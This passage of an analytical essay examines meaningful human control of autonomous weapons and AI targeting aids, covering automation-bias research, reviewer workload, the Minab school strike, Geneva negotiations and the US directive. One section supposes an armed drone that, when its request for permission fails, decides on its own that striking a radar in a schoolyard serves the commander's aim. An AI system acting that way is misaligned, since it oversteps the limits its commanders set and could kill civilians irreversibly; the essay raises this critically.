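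The brigade can't use this classification to judge the Harpy until it decides why it wants a person involved. If it wants someone to answer for the strike, the Harpy at L5 could be acceptable, because the brigade might only need to name the officer who sets the search area and keep a record of the orders. If it wants to protect the school, the Harpy at L5 would not be acceptable, because that requires someone who can see the yard at noon.

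Amoroso and Tamburrini already give human control three roles that are purposes in this sense, but they look for one level of control that fulfils all three. Davidovic's approach would make it easier to assign the roles to different people at different times, which suits the way large armed forces work. It would also let a brigade pick whichever purpose its weapon serves and ignore the rest. Requiring every role to be filled prevents that, so Davidovic's classification seems more useful for designing the details of human control than for deciding whether a weapon has enough of it.

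Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviewed proposals from 2013 to 2021 and combined their common elements into a sequence. It is a sequence for the "deployer", the person who decides to use the weapon:

1. Awareness: the deployer learns how the weapon works, what the area is like and how each will affect the other.
2. Weaponeering: the deployer decides whether to use this weapon at all.
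3. Context control: the deployer restricts the weapon's targets, area and running time, and may keep a link to a supervisor.
4. Prediction: knowledge of the weapon and limits on its use allow the deployer to foresee what it will do.
5. Accountability: the deployer can fairly answer for the result, having known enough and made the choices that led to it.

After the attack, staff assess what happened and use the lessons next time. Each step depends on the earlier ones, but tighter limits on a weapon can make up for poor knowledge of it. For example, a commander who does not fully understand a weapon's software might confine it to an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes.

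In the valley, the deployer should know that the enemy's radars can move and that the Harpy cannot detect what is next to them. The deployer would then have to choose another weapon or set much tighter limits. If the brigade confined the Harpy to the uninhabited ridge for one hour, Kwik might accept this, because the framework leaves open whether a live link to a supervisor is necessary. The framework is based on common ground among writers, and they disagreed too sharply on that point to settle it. Wood would probably accept the restricted use too, because he thinks a weapon can be permissible even if nobody oversees it at the moment of attack.

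Amoroso and Tamburrini would refuse unless an hour on the ridge counts as a tight enough limit, and they give no figure. Here too, it would help to know who has looked at the ridge and how recently. If scouts can see all of it and no road leads to it, the risk to civilians is small and Kwik's more permissive answer is reasonable. It is much less reasonable if the brigade has only that morning's photographs.

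Hepworth and colleagues want to replace human control with "meaningful human command". Kate Devitt introduced the term in 2023, proposing that commanders give machines instructions in advance, much as patients leave instructions about their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a practice going back to the Prussian army in which commanders explain what to achieve and why, set limits and let subordinates work out how. They propose including machines among those subordinates.

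Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional unarmed vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't arrive, then takes the detour anyway because the commander's main aim is to save the soldier's life. The commander approves the detour after learning of it. Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success for mission command.

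The decision was probably right for an ambulance, since waiting could have killed the soldier. With a weapon, waiting is usually safer for bystanders. Suppose the commander tells an armed drone to destroy the radars in the valley but to ask before striking near a building. At noon it finds the radar in the schoolyard, and its request for permission doesn't get through. At L3 it would have to hold its fire, and the radar would remain for another day. If it behaved like the ambulance, it might decide that destroying the radar served the commander's main aim, and the strike could kill children, which later approval could not undo.

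Hepworth and colleagues do not apply their proposal to such a drone. They say that machines must stay within legal and ethical limits, so they could bar the machine from ever relaxing the rule about buildings. A drone that always held fire when it could not ask would give the same result as L3 in this case. It would still have to recognise a building, and commanders would have to work out in advance which of their orders were absolute.

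The Harpy would do badly under human command because it is too simple to interpret a commander's aims. Hepworth and colleagues consider greater autonomy necessary for their proposal, so a commander would need a more sophisticated weapon and would give it more freedom. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude nearly the opposite about such weapons, treating learned decision-making as a reason for closer control. Which approach is wiser depends largely on whether tests before a battle can show how the weapon will behave during one. That would be hard to show for a weapon that may encounter a radar beside a school while an enemy tries to deceive it.

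The comparison with human subordinates also has limits. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust cannot exist between a commander and a machine, and substitute the commander's confidence in the machine's performance. But armies give lieutenants freedom partly because lieutenants answer for how they use it. A lieutenant who destroys the radar despite seeing the children can face a court martial, but a drone cannot, and the commander who sent it may have told it to spare the school.

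## Whether the person in control can exercise it

A rule that assigns a weapon to L1, L2 or L3 determines who makes the decision, but that person may still approve whatever the software proposes. This happens when people trust the software too readily, have too little time or too many targets, can't check what it tells them, or work for superiors who want them to approve.

### Trusting the machine too readily

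Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, someone follows a machine's bad advice, as when an officer bombs a clinic because software labelled it a barracks. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, an officer might attack a real barracks without noticing the ambulances outside because no warning appeared on the screen.

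In the classic experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students on a basic flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that signaled when to respond to gauges and map positions, and half had only the instruments. The researchers told the students that the instruments were always right but the aid could be wrong. Aviation Today (2000) reported that students with the aid obeyed about 65% of its false prompts, even though the instruments showed that the prompts were wrong. They also missed 41% of the events that the aid missed, while students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events.

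Even so, the aid improved performance overall. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, records that students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Students with the aid underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors. An army could therefore be right to adopt such software and still find that its reviewers miss the errors they are there to catch.

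Professional pilots did no better in related trials. According to Aviation Today, nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning, even though they could have checked five other indicators. Afterwards they wrote that a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots also tended to remember supporting signs that had never appeared. This is a problem for military inquiries, because an officer who sincerely reports having checked a target may be wrong.

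Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the question in a national security setting. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to study a partly hidden picture and answer. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a middling background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident. But the switching rate includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so it measures reliance on the machine better than error.

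A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated the two by comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had been to university. The cadets did the same task in May 2025. In the easier rounds, where a careful viewer could see that the AI was wrong, the predicted rate of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still under way, while civilians made almost no distinction.

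This is the best evidence so far that people with military training can resist automation bias, but it doesn't carry over easily to combat. The cadets were identifying pictures for a few bonus points on a course, and no lives were at stake. More importantly, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate. An officer whose software has been right 200 times in a row may be much less alert than a cadet whose adviser keeps making mistakes. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants got a second look only after receiving advice.

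Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably includes many trials in which the first answer already agreed with the advice, so it is weak evidence of distrust. Distrust can still be deadly. By their account, the computer aboard the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overruled it.

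Other research suggests that laboratory studies may overstate the problem. Of the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task that resembled their real work. Targeting staff are experts with a strong reason to avoid mistakes, but they work in organisations that can encourage them to defer to the system. Horowitz and Kahn point to two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Faulty automated identification and an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings both contributed.

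### Twelve minutes or seventy-two seconds

Even an unbiased reviewer needs time. In a hypothetical case, ten reviewers each have two hours before a wave of strikes, or 1,200 minutes in total. That allows 12 minutes per target if the software nominates 100 targets, but only 72 seconds if it nominates 1,000.

The times below for each check are hypothetical. The first five rows cover the duty to verify a target, divided into elements as Sari does, and the last row covers proportionality.

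| Check | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the nomination and the reasons for it | 1 |
| Find a recent picture and compare it with the old one | 3 |
| Look for a second source and judge how reliable both are | 3 |
| Decide whether the object is a military objective | 1 |
| Confirm that the coordinates belong to that object | 1 |
| Estimate the civilian harm and weigh it against the military advantage | 3 |

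With 100 nominations, a reviewer has just enough time for everything in the table. No time is left to choose a smaller bomb or a quieter hour, which the rule on precautions may also require, or to take a last look before the strike. With 1,000 nominations, a reviewer can read each file and have 12 seconds left. That might be enough to glance at the coordinates, but the reviewer would have to take everything else on trust. Giving each of the 1,000 targets the full 12 minutes would take 200 hours of work, so the army would need 100 reviewers instead of ten, or 20 hours instead of two.

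An army could object that the reviewers are only the last stage, and that other staff may have spent weeks on each target. If so, 72 seconds could be enough to confirm that nothing has changed, provided the file shows when someone last looked at the target and what they saw. The army could also sort the targets by difficulty. If reviewers spend 30 seconds on each of 900 easy ones, they have seven and a half minutes for each of the other 100. This is sensible if the easy targets are warships at sea, but dangerous if "easy" only means that the software gave them a high confidence score, because a school that a database still lists as a barracks would count as easy too.

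The law sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and requires only feasible precautions. But the commander partly controls how many targets are nominated. A commander who could attack 100 targets today and the rest over the following nine days can't easily claim that a proper review was infeasible. The claim is much stronger if the targets are missile launchers about to fire.

These numbers are plausible. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, needed about twenty people to match a targeting cell that had over two thousand during the invasion of Iraq. This is far more efficient, but it leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

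### Habsora and Lavender in Gaza

Israel has used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Habsora ("the Gospel") and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected fighters. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said in a 2023 interview that one such system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting, whereas staff had once produced about 50 a year.

Accounts differ on how carefully people reviewed the results from Lavender, an Israeli army system. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published the testimony of six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system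 as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They argue that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The six officers' accounts may be accurate for their own units but not for the whole army, and outsiders can't settle the question without the system's logs.

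The two explanations have different remedies. If reviewers approved names without properly checking them, better training or more time might help. If commanders had decided that a weak match was good enough, even an attentive reviewer would have approved the same names, and the fault would lie with whoever set the threshold.

### Outputs that nobody can check

A reviewer needs independent information to check a recommendation. An American strike in Iran shows the harm that can result when every record a reviewer sees comes from the same source.

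On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and other counts are as high as 175. Most of the dead were children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a neighbouring military compound. Satellite pictures indicate that walls and separate entrances separated it from the compound by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and playground markings. The head of US Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

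The United States' wide use of Maven in the war is also well established. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

Much of the rest comes from unnamed officials. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a tool not linked to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Bloomberg's sources described an unreleased Pentagon review that blamed outdated intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan (2026) relays Bloomberg's account under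 a headline that goes further than those findings, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it didn't.

Other sources disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites people who attribute the mistake to human error. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* also treats human error as the key factor. But EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site, and adds that the unpublished inquiry leaves AI's role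 unresolved.

Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Pentagon officials said that Maven does not select targets independently and that human commanders decide on strikes.

Maven may have passed on an old record, and a person may still have approved the strike in good faith. As Semafor points out, reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Five people who consult the same wrong entry amount to only one check. If staff relied on Maven to warn them about stale intelligence, they made an error of omission much like those of Skitka's students, who stopped watching their gauges when the aid was silent.

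Machine recognition creates a related difficulty when the reviewer sees a label but not the evidence for it. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by the Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then, but a reviewer who sees only the word "launcher" still can't tell whether the picture was clear or taken through cloud.

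### Pressure to approve

Reviewers sometimes approve a target despite having doubts, because rejecting it is harder. Suppose approving a target takes one click, while rejecting it requires a written explanation to a colonel who has promised the general 1,000 strikes by morning. Nobody has ordered the reviewer to approve targets, but rejecting 200 of them would take courage.

The public evidence about the Iran war concerns the institution more than any particular reviewer. For *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, Allam (2026) spoke to more than a dozen current and former national security staff, who said that the Trump administration had lowered the rank needed to authorise lethal force and widened the categories of target. The administration also ended a programme to reduce civilian harm in 2025. According to Bloomberg's sources, Central Command's civilian-harm team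 shrank from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly criticised "stupid rules of engagement" shortly after the war began.

Asked about the school, Hegseth said the United States never targets civilians. That denies deliberate murder but doesn't address whether reviewers had the time and backing to catch a mistake. "Target vetting", in which staff test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is an important check, but American doctrine makes it optional. It remains unclear whether anyone requested it before the strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

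### Schwarz's case that control may be impossible

The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that better management can solve these problems. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), published on the ICRC's blog, she argues that technology is more than a tool people use for their own ends. A smartphone, for example, changes what its owner pays attention to and what other people expect of them. Schwarz thinks military AI likewise changes how soldiers make decisions and gradually removes their room for moral judgement. She describes three limits on control.

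To explain the cognitive limit, Schwarz draws on Sharkey and distinguishes slow, deliberate reasoning from the quick, automatic kind people use for routine matters. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, fits scraps of information into a familiar story and ignores missing evidence. People tend to fall back on it when they work with computers, especially fast ones. Schwarz accepts that training and experience might help, but fears that people can't form an accurate picture of how an AI system works, and so won't recognise when it is failing.

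The epistemic limit is about what anyone can know. An AI system works only with what someone has turned into data. It may reliably recognise a chair or a cat, but friendship, enmity and identity are much harder to label. Even the system's programmers may not understand its reasoning. Schwarz compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms wiped 600 points off the Dow Jones index within minutes and investigators took years to work out why.

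Fast weapons leave a supervisor no time to use a veto. Schwarz adds that software that predicts threats creates a sense of urgency, which could lead people to count more attacks as "necessary" and more dangers as "imminent". She concludes that a legal standard of human control may be useful, but that nobody should mistake it for real moral agency.

Her argument about speed is convincing for a weapon that fires unless someone stops it, but weaker for decision-support systems, because a recommendation can wait until someone has read it. The West Point results are modest evidence against her pessimism about how people think, since the cadets followed wrong advice fairly rarely.

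The epistemic argument sets too high a standard, because a reviewer doesn't have to understand how software reached a conclusion to test whether it is true. In Minab, a recent photograph of the playground would have been more useful than a full explanation of Maven's algorithms. But if software marks a man as a fighter because of a pattern in his telephone calls, a reviewer may have no independent evidence to check this against, and Schwarz's doubt is then well founded.

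Her broader claim about technology is harder to dismiss. Software that saves an army hours of analysis could give reviewers more time for checking, but an army at war is more likely to use those hours for extra targets, as the United States seems to have done in Iran. The technology doesn't make this inevitable, but people will keep control only if someone with authority protects it.

### What training, design and workload limits can do

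Skitka tested several remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Each session included six false prompts. After ordinary training, participants followed an average of 3.84 of them. Those whose trainers told them they must verify every prompt followed 3.31. Those who learned about errors of omission and commission, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, about a third fewer than after ordinary training but still 43% of the false prompts.

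Adding a second crew member made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each prompt. None of the remedies reduced errors of omission. These results are discouraging for an army that plans to require two signatures or a warning label, because both are easy to adopt and appear to provide control.

Accountability has a similar weakness. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Naming a responsible officer therefore won't make that officer careful, and may only create a scapegoat.

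Better design may help more. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with a recommendation and verify it independently, whereas overly simple or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Reviewers could also have to record their own judgement before they see the software's. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, but the researchers didn't test the reverse order, so the effect of the order is unknown.

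The American military has mainly changed the software and its procedures. According to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the Minab strike. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and staff have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Such flags might well have saved the school, but they could also lead reviewers to stop looking when no flag appears. Maven still can't correct the official database. No public figures show how many errors the changes catch.

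A limit on workload is the simplest remedy, although none of these experiments tested one. In the invented example, the army could forbid ten reviewers from approving more than 100 targets in two hours. A commander who wanted 1,000 would have to find more reviewers, wait or accept fewer strikes. This would slow the army somewhat, but it would stop commanders from meeting a deadline by quietly dropping checks.

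### Signs that control is nominal

Approval rates are easy to collect, but a high rate is hard to interpret because reviewers who approve 98% of target nominations may have excellent software or may not be reading the files. A better test is whether the rate changes when the nominations get worse. If a recognition system's accuracy halves in fog and reviewers still approve the same share of nominations, they are probably not checking them.

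An average review time can hide very short reviews. Reviewers who spend one minute on each of 90 targets and 111 minutes on each of ten others average 12 minutes per target. An inspector should compare the shortest reviews with the time it takes to open a second picture. The system's logs would also show whether the reviewer opened one, and how old that picture was.

The best test of reviewers is to plant errors. Suppose inspectors add 50 false nominations to a list of 1,000. Reviewers who catch 40 match the careful reviewer in the earlier example, and those who catch five match the weak one. With only 50 planted errors, a measured catch rate of 80% could be off by about eleven percentage points in either direction, so inspectors would have to repeat the test. They should also count how many sound nominations the reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted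 error.

Errors planted to test reviewers have to resemble real ones, because obvious errors test very little. A school that still appears in the database as a naval building, for example, tests whether reviewers look beyond the file. Inspectors must also make sure that no planted target can ever reach a pilot, so exercises are the safest place to start. But people may be more careful in an exercise than at four in the morning during a war, so a good score there is an upper estimate of how they will do in combat.

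Inspectors should also trace what happens to rejected targets. If a commander regularly sends them to a different reviewer, the power to refuse is weak even when the reviewers are alert.

An armed force could gather most of this from its own computer logs, but outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon had not formally released its findings on the Minab strike after more than 120 days. The findings were still unpublished in late October.

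## How states have written the constraint into law and policy

An international agreement could require armed forces to give the people who control weapons enough time, information and power to refuse. States have spent three years drafting the elements of such an agreement in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their Group of Governmental Experts had to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so diplomats were drafting the contents without knowing whether the agreement would become a treaty.

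The group worked from a "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised between rounds of talks. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists versions dated 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, then drafts of a final report from 7 July and 3 September. The group adopted the report on 4 September. Any of the convention's 128 member states could block the report, so the changes between versions are a fair guide to how much human control all the states would accept.

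### Which weapons the text covers

The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. It must be able to identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets, so the draft covers the Harpy even though people load its library of radar signals.

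The word "identify" was disputed for two years. Negotiators dropped it in May 2025 and restored it in December, and the final report kept it. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that some observers feared the word would narrow the definition, because a state could give a person a small part in identifying targets and then claim that its weapon was not autonomous. Sari, in the Lieber Institute article, also advised dropping the word, because people and machines each do part of the identifying in any such weapon.

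The report's definition covers weapons and components "operating together" if they can identify, select and engage a target by themselves and cause loss of life by doing so. In den Bosch told the group that "operating together" means much the same as the old wording, "functionally integrated". Sari disagrees in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), arguing that the new wording is looser. A weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording. Under the new wording, in a network where any sensor might pass a target to any launcher, a sensor could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it can contribute. A state might then have to review the sensor's legality as if it were an autonomous weapon.

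On the last day, In den Bosch put two understandings on record, according to a United Nations transcript. The first was that the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. The second was that the report excludes weapons sent against a "specific group of targets" only if the attackers determined that group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. If they name only a class of target and the weapon finds the members, the report applies.

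This is close to the line Amoroso and Tamburrini drew between homing munitions fired at a known column of tanks and a Brimstone missile searching an area. But the two understandings are hard to reconcile, because the first depends on what a weapon can do and the second on whether people have chosen the target in a particular mission. A Brimstone can always search for its own target, so under the first understanding the report seems to cover it even when an operator is pointing a laser at a lorry. Under the second, the report seems not to cover it in that case, because a person has chosen the lorry.

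### What the draft prohibits and what it asks for

The text has two tiers. In the December draft, the first tier prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. It also prohibits any attack on civilians, and any use of a LAWS if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances.

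Nearly all of this repeats law that already applies to every weapon. The rule about effects is the most useful part, because it depends on where and when people use the weapon. A brigade that sends a Harpy over empty desert can anticipate its effects well enough. If the brigade sends the Harpy over an inhabited valley for hours, it can anticipate that the weapon will hit a radar but not who will be standing nearby.

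The second tier covers the remaining weapons. Under it, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that their use and effects comply with international law. The draft does not define this phrase, but it lists measures that states "should" take. The table matches these measures to the three roles of the person in control.

| Measure in the December draft | Role it mainly serves | What it leaves open |
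|---|---|---|
| Limit target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Safeguard | How tight the limits must be |
| Keep the weapon within a perimeter and to military objects | Safeguard | What happens to people inside the objects |
| Make it possible to deactivate the weapon in time, and/or have it disable or destroy itself | Safeguard | Whether a timer can replace a supervisor |
| Stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission | Safeguard and responsibility | What "significantly" means |
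| Keep a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations | Responsibility | Whether the human must assess each attack |
| Test the weapon, and train and instruct its users | Safeguard and responsibility | What standard testing and training must meet |
| Provide interfaces that people can understand | Safeguard and responsibility | What the screen must show |
| Ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Moral agency | Whether anyone must decide that a person should die |

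Most of the measures are sensible and serve the safeguard role. Their weakness is that they set no numerical limits. An order confining a weapon to "the valley, six hours, one strike" limits its area, duration and number of engagements, but still permits the strike on the schoolyard. The ICRC told the group that the measures deliberately set no thresholds and reflect what armed forces already do, so it opposed weakening them further.

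The draft also covers the responsibility role fairly well. Another part of it says that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines" and requires states to have ways of investigating incidents. But the clause on legal assessment hides a disagreement, because its wording is ambiguous enough for both sides to accept. Sari reads it as meaning that a human must be answerable for the assessment, while the ICRC's position is that a human must make it.

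Only half a sentence covers the moral agency role. A commander could give due regard to ethics when approving a month of drone patrols without ever thinking about any person the drones might kill.

### Moving the word "human"

In the last week of talks, In den Bosch suggested replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". In the original, "human" applies to both nouns, but in the new version "control" can be read as including software limits, procedures and anything else that constrains a weapon.

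The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the debate, shows that delegates understood this. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon in operation. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, the planning of a mission and the decision to activate. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs, and that the critical thing is for people to make the legal judgements. Portugal had already argued that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but said they could accept the new one.

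One proposed edit would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore objected that nobody could do this in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, and that constant control contradicts the idea of autonomy. The objection is sound for Iron Dome but much weaker for a drone that circles for hours, and a rule could have treated the two differently.

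The ICRC agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself, a concession its public campaign might not suggest. It said the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack. This is close to Wood's view that commanders can stay in control through the limits they set before launch. But the ICRC regards every one of the listed measures as necessary, whereas Canada described them as neither obligations nor cumulative. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" were turning safeguards into options.

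The adopted report kept the new word order. Before its adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and does not require constant direct control. One government's statement doesn't settle what the text means, but the wording easily fits Türkiye's reading, which would allow a weapon to work at L5 if somebody had exercised good judgement before launching it.

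### What negotiators took out

Under the December draft, states were to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that cannot be used lawfully, but could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. Observers called this exception a loophole because it was borrowed from the treaty banning cluster munitions without that treaty's reporting duties. The entire paragraph was later deleted. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the loss, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk of weapons being diverted.

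The limit on targets also weakened. The December draft restricted LAWS to "military objects", which the ICRC takes to mean things that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, but that restriction was gone by July. The version that delegates debated in the final week also lacked the earlier limit on the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC all asked for it to be restored. This limit matters most for swarms. Without it, fifty drones that would have been allowed one strike each could keep attacking until they ran out of ammunition, even if the limits on area and hours stayed the same.

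Observers noticed in January that the December draft lacked previously agreed language on predictable, traceable and reliable systems. The June version restored it, added "explainable", and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to have all four qualities. The July draft of the report kept this requirement. By September some delegations were objecting that these were not agreed terms in humanitarian law and that states had no shared interpretation of them. In den Bosch, who did not name the objectors, kept the paragraph in the draft of 3 September but added explanations of the terms and changed a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon into a duty to ensure that it can be understood.

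When he presented the adopted report the following week, he described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of LAWS "can be understood", but mentioned none of the four terms. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that preparatory meeting, also records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost.

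"Can be understood" is a weaker test than "predictable", because users may understand that a weapon behaves erratically in fog. The ban on effects that nobody can anticipate partly compensates for this, but it doesn't replace traceability. Sari had argued that a commander should hand a verification task to a machine only if they can anticipate its performance and account for it afterwards. After a strike on a school, investigators need a record of what the weapon detected and why it attacked, and a weapon may not produce one even if its general behaviour is well understood.

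### The American directive

The United States has had its own rule, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, and the current debate refers mostly to the 2023 version. Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately vague, but the directive adds fairly specific requirements. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get operator input before continuing. Its interface must show trained operators the system's status and give them clear ways to switch functions on and off.

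The directive bans no class of weapon and relies instead on officials to refuse approval. Senior Pentagon leaders must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised defensive weapons that protect bases and ships from missiles don't need this approval, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. The review is a real check when the officials are cautious, but in wartime the people who can waive it may work closely with the people who want the weapon.

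A presidential order of June 2026 told the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, so the deadline fell in September at the latest. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published a new version. A revision could keep the phrase about human judgement while removing the senior review, the waiver and the duty to stop or ask, so those are the parts to compare with the 2023 text. Congress has also been considering clauses on autonomous weapons in the annual defence bill. A statute would last longer than a directive because a defence secretary cannot rewrite it.

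### What each formula would forbid

Applying the three formulas to the same cases is the simplest way to compare them. The verdicts below are inferences from the wording. Those for "meaningful human control" assume that someone must fill all three roles, which not every supporter of the phrase would accept.

| Case | "Meaningful human control" | Geneva report | US directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
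| Harpy searching an inhabited valley for hours | Forbidden | Forbidden only if users cannot anticipate and limit its effects | Possible after senior review |
| Phalanx defending a ship, with a supervisor | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed without senior review |
| Weapon that a person fires whenever a light bulb comes on | Forbidden | Probably not covered | Forbidden by the rule on interfaces |
| Contact mine adrift in a shipping lane | Forbidden | Not covered | Not covered |
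| Bombing from a list of names that an officer signed unread | Forbidden | Not covered | No rule on how the officer reviews the list |

The formulas differ most in substance when applied to the Harpy. A supporter of meaningful human control objects that nobody can see the schoolyard at noon. The Geneva report's test is whether the users could anticipate the effects when they launched, and a brigade with good intelligence from that morning might say they could. The American directive's test is whether the weapon did what its commander intended, within the intended area and time, which it did.

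In the light bulb case, a person presses a button before every shot without knowing why. The American rule covers this weapon, but the Geneva text probably doesn't, because a person intervenes each time. At a meeting beside the September talks, campaigners spoke of a "retreat from 'meaningful'", the word that had excluded this kind of control.

### The weapons left outside

The narrow scope is unsurprising, since the group's mandate mentioned only lethal autonomous weapons and mines have their own protocol under the same convention. The December draft also affirms that humanitarian law governs all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future". States therefore accept that the law of attack has no exceptions for old technology, but they have applied human control only to lethal autonomous weapons.

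The text does not cover contact mines, because they do not identify targets. A modern sea mine that detects the engine noise of a particular class of warship is harder to exclude, since it arguably identifies, selects and engages. Decision-support systems fall outside the definition because a person decides on the attack. On Sari's broad reading, a program could become part of an autonomous weapon if it sent targets directly to one, but Maven and Lavender would remain outside the definition as long as a person approved each strike.

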